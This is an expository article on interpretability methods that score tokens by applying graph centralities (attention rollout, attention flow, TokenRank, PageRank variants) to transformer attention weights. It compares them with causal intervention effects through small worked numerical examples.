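# Does graph centrality over attention show what a transformer relies on?

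## Attention graphs, centrality and what it means to rely on a token

A transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, handles a text as a sequence of small pieces. Numbers called attention weights control how much information passes from one piece to another. Because each weight connects two pieces, the weights form a network. Network science has hundreds of formulas, called centralities, for ranking the nodes of a network by importance. Several methods apply these formulas, or similar ones, to attention to try to identify the words a prediction depends on. Checking a ranking requires changing a word or a part of the model and measuring the effect on the output, and the measured effect may not match the ranking.

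### What happens in a transformer layer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The model then makes its prediction from the final vector at one position, called the readout position. In a language model that predicts the next word, this is the position of the last token. In many classifiers, it is the position of CLS, a special token added to the text for this purpose.

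A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several heads that run side by side, each with its own trained matrices. For position $i$, one head calculates a weight on every position $j$ that it can read from:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's internal vectors. The expression in brackets scores how well the two positions match. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Most large language models mask out later positions, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

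Each position also supplies a value vector, $x_j W_V$. The head averages the value vectors using the weights $a_{ij}$ and multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_O$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the query and key matrices determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what information it transmits. Much of the trouble with attention scores arises because they capture where a head attends but not what it transmits.

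Both blocks add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update of position $i$ in layer $l$ as follows (leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors):

$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l\!\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}\right)$$

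The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the sums run over heads $h$ and over the positions $j$ that position $i$ can attend to. FFN is the feed-forward block, which has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

Attention heads read from the current position and earlier ones, while the feed-forward block works on each position alone, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal account of the architecture. The best reason to take a graph of attention weights seriously is that any effect an earlier token has on the readout position must therefore pass through attention somewhere.

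### From weights to a graph

The attention graph has one node for every token position at every layer, counting the input as a layer, so ten tokens in a six-layer model give seventy nodes. An edge with weight $a_{ij}$ joins position $i$ in one layer to position $j$ in the layer below. The graph is directed and has no cycles, because every edge leads from one layer to the next. Each layer's weights form a square matrix whose rows are the receiving positions and whose columns are the positions read from. Each row sums to one, but the columns need not.

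Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two scores based on this graph and made two simplifications that many later users have kept. They averaged the weights over the heads in each layer, and they represented the residual connection as an extra edge from each position to itself by averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix. For example, if the third token has weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the first three tokens, the adjusted weights are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.75. The equal split is a convention, since the architecture doesn't force the attention block's output to be as large as the vector it is added to.

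The graph keeps $a_{ij}$ from the layer equation but discards $x_j W_{OV}$, the vector that the weight multiplies, and the whole feed-forward block. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone do not reflect the magnitude of those vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a position whose transformed vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, while a weight of 0.05 on a very long vector can add a good deal. The graph also describes only one run, because the weights change when the tokens do.

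Attention graphs are easy to confuse with other graphs of the same models. Ferrando and colleagues describe a causal graph whose nodes are the model's computations, such as heads and feed-forward blocks, and whose edges are the activations that pass between them. A circuit is a part of such a graph that carries out a particular task. In other graphs, the nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations. Features are often found with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses dense activations as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Head 17 of layer 13 is the same node whatever the input, whereas a node in the attention graph is a position in one particular text. A high score therefore identifies a component of the model in the causal graph but a word in the attention graph, so evidence that centrality works on one kind of graph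 is weak evidence about the other.

### Four centralities and what they assume

Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, defines a centrality as any function that gives each node a number for its structural importance. The idea dates from studies of communication networks in the 1950s. Hundreds of measures now exist, and more than forty new ones appear each year. Shvydun calls defining centrality "an inherently ill-posed problem", because a node's importance depends on both the network's shape and the process that runs on it.

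*Centralities in complex networks* (Bovet and Makse, 2021) gives formulas for four common centrality measures. The simplest is degree, which is the number of a node's edges or the sum of their weights. In an attention matrix, a token's column sum is the total attention it receives. Degree ignores everything more than one step away, so it suits cases in which only direct contact matters.

Betweenness measures how often a node $v$ lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

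$$c_B(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma(s,t\,|\,v)}{\sigma(s,t)}$$

where $\sigma(s,t)$ counts the shortest paths from $s$ to $t$ and $\sigma(s,t\,|\,v)$ counts those that pass through $v$. The formula fits an indivisible item, such as a parcel, that always takes a shortest route, with equal traffic between every pair of nodes. A variant in *A measure of betweenness centrality* drops the shortest-route assumption and counts how often random walks between two nodes pass through a third.

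Under eigenvector centrality, a node is important if its neighbours are important: $c(i) \propto \sum_j A_{ij}\,c(j)$, where $A$ is the matrix of edge weights. This models influence as spreading in full along every edge, over walks of any length. Bovet and Makse note that eigenvector centrality is zero for every node in a directed graph without cycles, and the layered attention graph is such a graph. A score of this type for attention therefore has to be calculated on a different graph, such as one defined by a single attention matrix, with one node per token.

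PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, follows a random surfer who usually takes one of the links on the current page and now and then jumps to a page at random:

$$c(i) = \alpha \sum_j c(j)\, S_{ji} + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

$S_{ji}$ is the chance of moving from node $j$ to node $i$, $\alpha$ is the chance of following a link at all, and $N$ is the number of nodes. Here a node divides its value among its outgoing edges, so giving more to one neighbour leaves less for the others.

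*Centrality and Network Flow* (Borgatti, 2005) classifies flows by the kind of route they take and by whether what flows moves on or leaves a copy behind. Simulations showed that the standard centrality formulas give wrong answers for flows other than those they were designed for. *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) tested this on four sets of recorded movements. One set came from a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Five players went from "Train" to "Apple", and none found a shortest path, which takes three clicks. All five passed through "Food", which is not on any shortest path between the two, and none visited "Scientific classification", which is. Across the four datasets, the standard rankings held up fairly well overall, but individual nodes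 changed rank a lot, including some near the top. This is a problem for attention scores, because people usually use them to identify the top few tokens in a single text.

Attention does not match any of the four pictures well. When a position reads from a token, the token's vector stays where it is, and any number of other positions can copy it in the same layer. This is closer to broadcasting than to the movement of a parcel or a surfer. *Rethinking centrality the role of dynamical processes in social network analysis* makes the same distinction for social networks. In a random walk, a node interacts with one other node at a time, which is a poor model of someone who sends a message to everybody at once. The random walk fits the receiving side better, since each reader's weights sum to one. But the reader receives a sum of vectors, so two tokens with large weights can push the output in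 opposite directions and cancel out, which cannot happen with parcels, surfers or water in pipes.

### Reliance

Centrality is a property of the graph alone. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when someone changes a token, component or connection and lets the rest of the model run normally. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of changing a component $c$ on input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{diff}\Big(f(x),\; f\big(x \,|\, \mathrm{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde h)\big)\Big)$$

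The first term is the model's ordinary output. The second is its output after an experimenter replaces the component's value with $\tilde h$; the "do" marks a value that was set deliberately rather than observed. The difference can be between probabilities or between logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, the value from a different input, or the original plus noise. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and the damage then reflects the unusual state as well as the loss of the component. Saying that a model relies on a token is therefore incomplete without specifying the replacement.

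It is also incomplete because "relies on" can mean more than one thing. An item is necessary if the behaviour fails when only that item is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. In the review "dull plot, dull acting", either "dull" is sufficient for a negative verdict, so neither is necessary. In "not good", both words are necessary and neither is sufficient. A test that removes one word at a time would give both "dull"s a low score, although the verdict depends entirely on them.

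Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, measured both properties for attention heads. They asked three models that handle images and text whether one object was, say, to the left or right of another, and ranked the heads by how well each one's output, copied from a run on one image into a run on the mirrored arrangement, restored the first answer. Then they replaced groups of heads with their average output and calculated

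$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(H) = \frac{\overline{F_H} - \overline{F_\emptyset}}{\overline{F_M} - \overline{F_\emptyset}}$$

where $\overline{F_H}$ is the average gap between the logits of the two answers when only the heads in $H$ work normally, $\overline{F_M}$ is the gap for the intact model, and $\overline{F_\emptyset}$ is the gap with every head averaged out. In the model Ministral3-3B, averaging out the top 7 of 832 heads removed more than 90% of the effect, so those heads were necessary. Keeping only those 7 restored practically nothing. Across the three models, faithfulness rose above one half only when 71 to 100% of the heads stayed in place. Anyone who had run only the first test might have reported that seven heads do the job.

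The third meaning concerns the route by which a head's output affects the prediction. The output can go straight to the prediction, or it can pass through a feed-forward block or a later head first. Removing the head changes all these routes at once and gives the total effect. Path patching can separate the direct part from the indirect part because it changes the signal only along chosen connections. Routes matter here because several graph scores add up paths, which implies that influence travelled along those paths. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a change upstream. When they do, any removal test will measure an effect smaller than the removed component's usual contribution.

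### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued in 2019 about the gap between a weight and its effect, in text classifiers much simpler than today's transformers. Typically a recurrent network read the text word by word, and one attention layer averaged the results into a single vector for the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the learned weights were often uncorrelated with importance measures based on gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly), and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero and rescaled the others. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main model, for 84 to 90% of test documents, the decision stayed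 the same whichever of the two they removed. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the trained component that produces them, and had searched for alternatives separately for each text. With 179 words in an average film review and a single number as output, such alternatives are bound to exist. They show that attention is not the only explanation, but it could still be one of several. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own results were mixed. On two news datasets, models with uniform weights did nearly as well as models with learned ones. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, a simple model that saw each word in isolation reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy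 with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with weights borrowed from a trained attention layer and 0.404 with uniform weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both camps argued mainly from experiments. Much of their disagreement was about what should count as an explanation.

The weights discussed so far were one step away from the decision. In the upper layers of a deep transformer, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so a large weight on the fourth position is no longer a large weight on the fourth word. Abnar and Zuidema saw this in a six-layer model trained to tell whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, where the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Citing Serrano and Smith's findings, they proposed tracing the weights back through all the layers to the input. Their attention rollout multiplies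 the weights along each path and adds up the products, while their attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. Stationary scores, which are related to PageRank, instead use the long-run behaviour of a random walk on the weights. Rollout and flow need only the attention weights, so they can run on any transformer without using the value vectors or the feed-forward blocks.

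## How scores are calculated from the attention graph

Rollout, flow and stationary scores start from the same attention weights, but they can rank the same tokens differently. An example small enough to work by hand shows why. Suppose a model has two layers and reads three tokens. It masks out later positions and makes its prediction from position 3. Averaged over heads, its attention weights are

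$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row of $W_1$ shows that position 3 puts 0.2 of its first-layer attention on token 1, 0.6 on token 2 and 0.2 on itself.

The simplest score is the readout position's row in the last layer, which here is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). It requires no extra computation. But it counts position 2's weight entirely toward token 2, even though 0.8 of position 2's first-layer attention went to token 1.

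### Attention rollout

Rollout deals with this mixing by following the weights down to the input. Abnar and Zuidema start from a simplified layer in which the vectors $X$ become $X + WX = (W + I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to one again, and the adjusted matrices are then multiplied across the layers:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \mathrm{Rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

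In the example,

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row of $A_2A_1$ sums the weights of all paths from the readout position to each token. Three paths lead to token 1. The path through position 1 has weight 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the one through position 2 has 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the one through position 3 has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, for a total of 0.34. Token 2 gets 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.30, and token 3 gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The scores are therefore (0.34, 0.30, 0.36). Token 3 ranks first, and it also had the most attention in the last layer, at 0.6.

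The identity matrix causes that. Multiplying the unadjusted matrices gives a third row of (0.76, 0.20, 0.04), which puts token 3 far behind in last place. The order also depends on how much weight the identity gets. If the residual connection gets 45% of the weight instead of 50%, token 1 leads token 3 by 0.38 to 0.31. The two tokens change places at a share of about 49%, so in a close case like this one, the ranking depends on the convention of splitting the weight equally.

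Rollout uses no information about the output, so it gives the same scores whichever class someone wants to explain. It also takes little compute. Abnar and Zuidema give its time complexity as $O(dn^2)$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. That is right for a single readout position, because the calculation can carry one row down through the layers. Computing scores for every position requires multiplying full matrices at each layer, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer by ordinary multiplication.

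### Rollout weighted by gradients

A photograph may contain both a cat and a dog, and the patches that support "cat" should differ from those that support "dog". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout cannot make this distinction. They also objected that it adds up contributions for and against a decision when these should cancel. Their remedy keeps the product over layers but changes the matrices:

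$$\bar A_l = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big]$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ holds the gradients of the chosen class's score, which measure how fast the score changes with each attention weight. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads.

$R_l$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total should stay the same. Chefer and colleagues proved that it does when a layer adds two sets of activations, but not in general when it multiplies them, as attention does with weights and values. Residual connections can also make the individual relevances useless even though their total is correct. For example, if the two inputs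 to a sum are 1,000 and −999, the output is 1, and the rule gives the inputs relevances of 1,000 and −999. The method therefore rescales relevance at both additions and multiplications. Because it passes relevance through every layer, it accounts for the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, which plain rollout leaves out.

A few months later the same three researchers published a simpler version. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, put the attention weights themselves in place of the relevances:

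$$\bar A_l = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot A_l)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_l R$$

In this formula, $A_l$ is the attention matrix without the identity added. The running score $R$ starts as the identity matrix, so the rule amounts to multiplying the matrices $I + \bar A_l$.

The three-token example doesn't include gradients, so the ones here are made up. Suppose there are two classes, "positive" and "negative", whose scores always move in opposite directions. The gradients of the "positive" score for the readout row of $W_2$ are (−0.5, 1, 0.5), and all first-layer gradients are zero. Multiplying by the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) gives (−0.2, 0.4, 0.1). Dropping the negative entry and adding the identity gives (0, 0.4, 1.1). For "negative", every gradient changes sign, and the result is (0.2, 0, 1). Token 2 therefore outranks token 1 for "positive", and their order reverses for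 "negative". Token 3's large score comes almost entirely from the identity.

Chefer and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models that process images and text separately and let each attend to the other. Gradient weighting tends to make the accumulated attention small compared with the identity matrix. When their method passes scores between image and text, it therefore rescales each row of the accumulated attention to sum to one, which gives it the same weight as the identity matrix.

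Dropping the negative products is also a choice. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries two alternatives, weighting attention by the complete gradient or by its absolute value. In the example, the products for "positive" would be (−0.2, 0.4, 0.1) with the complete gradient and (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) with the absolute value. The absolute version is meant to remove the classifier's influence, and here it gives both classes the same scores.

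All of these variants need a backward pass through the model for each class. They are also not centralities in the strict sense, because they use a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change. When a gradient-weighted score predicts the effect of removing a token, its accuracy may be partly due to the gradient rather than the shape of the attention graph.

### Attention flow

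Attention flow treats each edge weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the readout position if no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node in between, as much flows out as flows in. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, so its weight is the minimum of its edge weights, whereas rollout takes their product.

Abnar and Zuidema use the adjusted matrices for this score too. In the example, the readout position has edges of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to positions 1, 2 and 3 in the layer below. The flow to token 1 is

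$$\min(0.2,\,1) + \min(0.2,\,0.4) + \min(0.6,\,0.1) = 0.5$$

The maximum flow for token 2 is min(0.2, 0.6) + min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.5, and for token 3 it is min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6. Adding the minimums works because no two of these paths share an edge. In a deeper graph, many paths do share edges, and adding their minimums would exceed those edges' capacities. A maximum-flow algorithm is then needed to divide the flow among the paths so that the total is as large as possible.

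The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) sum to 1.6, although the edges leaving the readout position have a total capacity of only 1. This is possible because the algorithm runs separately for each token, and each run starts with every edge's full capacity available. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) sets out this procedure formally and extends it to models that generate text one token at a time, correcting each flow for the token's position.

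Flow scores token 2 as high as token 1, while rollout scored it lower. In rollout, the paths through positions 1 and 2 contributed 0.28 to token 1's score, while multiplication reduced token 2's strongest path, through position 3, from 0.3 to 0.18. Flow keeps that path at 0.3. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as giving the greatest possible spread of a token's identity, and found that it distributes scores more evenly over the most attended tokens.

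This evenness requires a lot of computation, because attention flow takes $O(d^2n^4)$ time. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, that is about ten trillion steps, against three million for rollout. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging word pieces such as "predict" and "ed". They also calculate flow for single heads, but warn that each layer mixes the outputs of its heads, so a head's input can include information from any head in the layer below. Tracking head 5 from layer to layer therefore may not track a single stream of information. Like rollout, attention flow gives the same scores whichever class is being explained.

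*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) saves time by calculating all the tokens' flows in a single run. It adds two artificial nodes to the graph, one joined to every position in the top layer and the other to every input token. However, a network can have many maximum flows, which can divide the same total differently among the tokens.

The example has this problem even with the readout position as the only source. The largest total flow is 1. We can reach it by sending position 1's 0.2 to token 1, position 2's 0.2 to token 2 and position 3's 0.6 to token 3, which gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). We can also reach it by sending the 0.2 from each of positions 1 and 2 to token 1 and dividing position 3's 0.6 into 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Token 3 ranks first in one maximum flow and last in the other. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the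 same problem in practice. They built the network in two equivalent ways, the second with every edge reversed and the two artificial nodes swapped. The totals agreed, but the flows differed for every combination of text length and number of layers they tried.

Their solution is to add a penalty that keeps the flow on each edge away from both zero and full capacity. The method minimises

$$-|f| \;-\; \mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

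where $|f|$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. This problem has exactly one solution. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, the shares in the example settle at about (0.34, 0.29, 0.37). These are very close to the rollout scores, though nothing guarantees that in general.

Generalized Attention Flow has three versions, which set edge capacities differently. AF uses attention weights averaged over heads, GF uses positive gradients, and AGF uses the positive part of attention multiplied by gradient. None of them adds an identity matrix, and only GF and AGF depend on the class. AF treats all top-layer positions alike, even though only the readout position's own attention in the last layer can affect the prediction. In GF and AGF, every other edge in that layer has a gradient of zero and so carries no flow. On a single ten-word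 sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured 2.3 seconds for each version and 0.15 seconds for rollout. They say the method's main limitation is that its running time grows with text length.

### TokenRank: the stationary score of one matrix

Because each row of an attention matrix sums to one, it can serve as a set of probabilities. A walker at position $i$ moves to position $j$ with probability $a_{ij}$. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, define TokenRank as the long-run share of time the walker spends at each token. This is the vector $\pi$ that a further step leaves unchanged:

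$$\pi W = \pi, \qquad \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

The usual way to find it is to start with equal shares and multiply by $W$ until the numbers stop changing. For $W_2$, the first step gives (0.63, 0.30, 0.07), the column sums divided by three. The second gives (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). The limit is (1, 0, 0) because token 1 can attend only to itself, so a walker that arrives there never leaves.

Some attention matrices have no single long-run answer, because the walk can get caught in separate groups of tokens or go round in a cycle. Erel and colleagues therefore add PageRank's random jumps. With damping of 0.85, the walker follows the attention weights 85% of the time, and each of the three tokens receives 0.05 from the random jumps. The shares then satisfy

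$$\pi_3 = 0.85(0.2\,\pi_3) + 0.05, \qquad \pi_2 = 0.85(0.5\,\pi_2 + 0.4\,\pi_3) + 0.05$$

The first equation gives $\pi_3 = 0.06$, the second gives $\pi_2 = 0.12$, and token 1 has the remaining 0.82.

Adding the identity matrix reversed the order of tokens 1 and 3 in rollout. For an undamped stationary score it makes no difference at all. Erel and colleagues show this in one line:

$$\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi W + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi = \pi$$

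The walker now stays put half the time, which slows the walk without changing its long-run distribution. How fast a walk settles depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of its matrix, which is 0.5 for $W_2$ and 0.75 for $A_2$. The remaining error therefore eventually halves at each step with $W_2$ but shrinks by only a quarter with $A_2$.

The proof doesn't cover the damped version. With damping of 0.85, replacing $W_2$ with $A_2$ changes the scores from (0.82, 0.12, 0.06) to (0.71, 0.19, 0.10), because a slower walker gets less far between jumps. Adding the identity is equivalent to lowering the damping from 0.85 to about 0.74. So residual connections have no effect on the undamped score, and they affect the damped score only as a change in damping would, although the damping parameter doesn't represent them.

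Erel and colleagues also define an outgoing score, which rates tokens by how much attention flows out of them. To compute it, they divide each column by its sum, transpose the matrix and run the same walk. For $W_2$ the undamped result is (0, 0, 1), the reverse of the incoming score. Anyone who reports a stationary score for an attention matrix therefore has to specify whether it is incoming or outgoing.

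Rollout uses each layer's matrix once, in the order the model applies them, while TokenRank applies one layer's matrix repeatedly. Starting from the readout position, two steps on $W_2$ give (0.68, 0.28, 0.04), whereas one step on $W_2$ followed by one on $W_1$ gives (0.76, 0.20, 0.04). Only the second calculation matches something the model does, since the model never runs its second layer twice. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention implements only direct influence. They present the repeated steps as a way to filter noise out of a single matrix, and they apply the method mostly to images, where patches of the same object attend to one another.

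The input is one attention matrix, either from a single head or averaged over several. When averaging, Erel and colleagues prefer to weight each head by the second-largest eigenvalue of its matrix. They hypothesize that a head whose walk settles slowly has more structure in its attention, since a walk on a random matrix settles almost at once. Each step of the walk takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. The score doesn't depend on the class or on the position the prediction comes from.

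### PageRank on the layered graph

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) runs PageRank on the whole attention graph, which has a node for every token at every layer. Its three variants use the same edge weights as the three versions of Generalized Attention Flow: averaged attention (PR-A), positive gradients (PR-G), or the positive part of attention multiplied by gradient (PR-AG). Only PR-A gives the same scores for every class, because its edge weights don't use gradients. The damping factor is 0.85, and random jumps are equally likely to land on any node.

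The algorithm builds an undirected graph, although the paper describing the method calls the graph directed and explains that the walker moves from a token to one in the next layer. For each layer, the algorithm puts the attention matrix in one block of the large weight matrix and its transpose in the mirror-image block. Every edge therefore has the same weight in both directions, and the walker can go up as easily as down.

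This matters because the long-run behaviour of a random walk on a two-way graph has a simple formula. Let $w_{uv} = w_{vu}$ be the weight between nodes $u$ and $v$, let $s_u$ be the sum of the weights at $u$, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $s_u$. The walker goes from $u$ to $v$ with probability $w_{uv}/s_u$. If the share of time at each node is $s_u/S$, then after one more step the share at $v$ is

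$$\sum_u \frac{s_u}{S}\cdot\frac{w_{uv}}{s_u} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_u w_{uv} = \frac{s_v}{S}$$

which is what it was before. On a connected graph no other set of shares has this property. Without damping, then, the score is proportional to the total weight of a node's edges, so PageRank reduces to weighted degree, the simplest centrality of all.

For an input token under PR-A, that total is its column sum in the first layer. In the example, the column sums of $W_1$ are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2, so the tokens' shares of the input-layer total are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The second layer's attention matrix, $W_2$, does not affect these shares.

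Damping makes the scores depend on more of the graph than degree alone. At a damping factor of 0.85, the walker makes a random jump every 6.7 steps on average, and the scores of the input tokens become (0.56, 0.31, 0.13), which keeps their order but narrows the gaps. Azarkhalili and colleagues say the method captures indirect influence over paths of all lengths, and they chose 0.85 because it is the standard value and keeps the calculation stable. On a two-way graph, however, only the jumps make the score differ from degree, so the longer the walker goes without one, the closer the score comes to degree.

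It is also unclear which degree the scores use, because the paper's written definition and its pseudocode conflict. The definition, which the figures above follow, assigns the rows of the attention matrix to the upper layer, while the pseudocode assigns them to the lower layer. Read literally, the pseudocode makes an input token's total under PR-A a row sum. Every row sums to one, so without damping all the input tokens would tie. Azarkhalili and colleagues find that PR-A spreads its scores almost evenly over the sentence "it is not too fast and not too slow". That would fit the pseudocode, although evenly spread attention could also produce it.

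Azarkhalili and colleagues restrict the method to encoder models, in which every position can attend to every other. They argue that in a model that masks later tokens, information could move in only one direction and importance would concentrate at one end of the text. This is true of a one-way graph, but the algorithm's graph is two-way whether or not the model masks later tokens. The three-token example is masked, and PageRank runs on it without difficulty.

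The stated time complexity is $O(kl^2t^2)$ for $k$ steps of the walk, $l$ layers and $t$ tokens. Edges join only neighbouring layers, so most of the large matrix is zeros. An implementation that skips them would need about $klt^2$ operations. On a standard set of short film reviews, Azarkhalili and colleagues measured average times of 4.0 seconds for PR-A, 4.9 for PR-AG, just under one for rollout and 4.3 for the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues.

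### How far the rankings disagree

The table lists the scores that need only attention weights. $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of steps in a random walk. None of these scores changes with the predicted class. The table omits gradient-weighted scores because they need information that the two matrices don't contain.

| Score | Attention used | Cost | Tokens 1, 2, 3 | Order |
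|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Readout row of last layer | None | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1 and 2 tie, then 3 |
| Rollout without identity | All layers | $Ln^2$ | 0.76, 0.20, 0.04 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Rollout | All layers | $Ln^2$ | 0.34, 0.30, 0.36 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Attention flow | All layers | $L^2n^4$ | 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 | 3, then 1 and 2 tie |
| TokenRank, undamped | One matrix | $kn^2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, then 2 and 3 tie |
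| TokenRank, damping 0.85 | One matrix | $kn^2$ | 0.82, 0.12, 0.06 | 1, 2, 3 |
| PR-A, damping 0.85 | All layers | $kL^2n^2$ | 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 | 1, 2, 3 |

Token 3 ranks first or last in every row, with one tie for last. The rank correlation between rollout and damped TokenRank is −0.5, though this means little with only three tokens. Rollout and flow rank token 3 first because adding the identity matrix gives the readout position a strong path down to its own token. The other scores either leave out the identity or are unaffected by it, and they favour token 1, which receives the most attention in both layers.

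The formulas differ less on tokens 1 and 2. Last-layer attention and flow score them equally, rollout scores token 1 slightly higher, and damped TokenRank gives token 1 almost seven times the score of token 2. The top-ranked token is either token 3 or token 1 depending on the formula, even with the same model, text and weights.

The two matrices aren't enough to determine which answer is right, because they leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. Two models could have the same $W_1$ and $W_2$, and therefore the same seven rows in the table, but rely on different tokens.

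## When a graph score equals a causal effect

In one simple kind of model, a token's rollout score equals the effect of changing that token. Real transformers differ from this model in several ways, and small examples show how large a gap each difference can create between the score and the effect.

### A model in which rollout is exact

Suppose each position holds a single number instead of a vector. Every layer replaces the number with a weighted average of the numbers in the layer below, using rollout's adjusted matrices $A_l$, and the weights stay the same whatever the tokens are. For input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output at the readout position $r$ is

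$$y = (A_L \cdots A_1\, x)_r = \sum_i R_i x_i$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout score of token $i$. Changing token $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ changes the output by $R_i(x_i' - x_i)$. The score is therefore the model's exact sensitivity to the token: raising $x_i$ by one raises the output by $R_i$. Setting the token to zero lowers the output by $R_i x_i$.

In the three-token example, the rollout scores are (0.34, 0.30, 0.36). If the tokens hold the numbers 0, 2 and 0.5, the output is 0.78. Setting each token alone to zero lowers the output by 0, 0.60 and 0.18. Token 2 has the largest effect and token 1 has none, but rollout ranks token 3 first and token 2 last. The rank correlation between the scores and the effects is −0.5, even though the model meets every assumption behind rollout. The scores correctly measure how sensitive the output is to each token's number, but the effect of removing a token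 also depends on how much its number changes.

A token's effect therefore also depends on what replaces it. If the experimenter replaces each token with the average of the three numbers, 0.83, the output changes by +0.28, −0.35 and +0.12. Token 1 now has the second-largest effect instead of the smallest. Rollout is guaranteed to rank the tokens correctly only if the replacement changes every token by the same amount.

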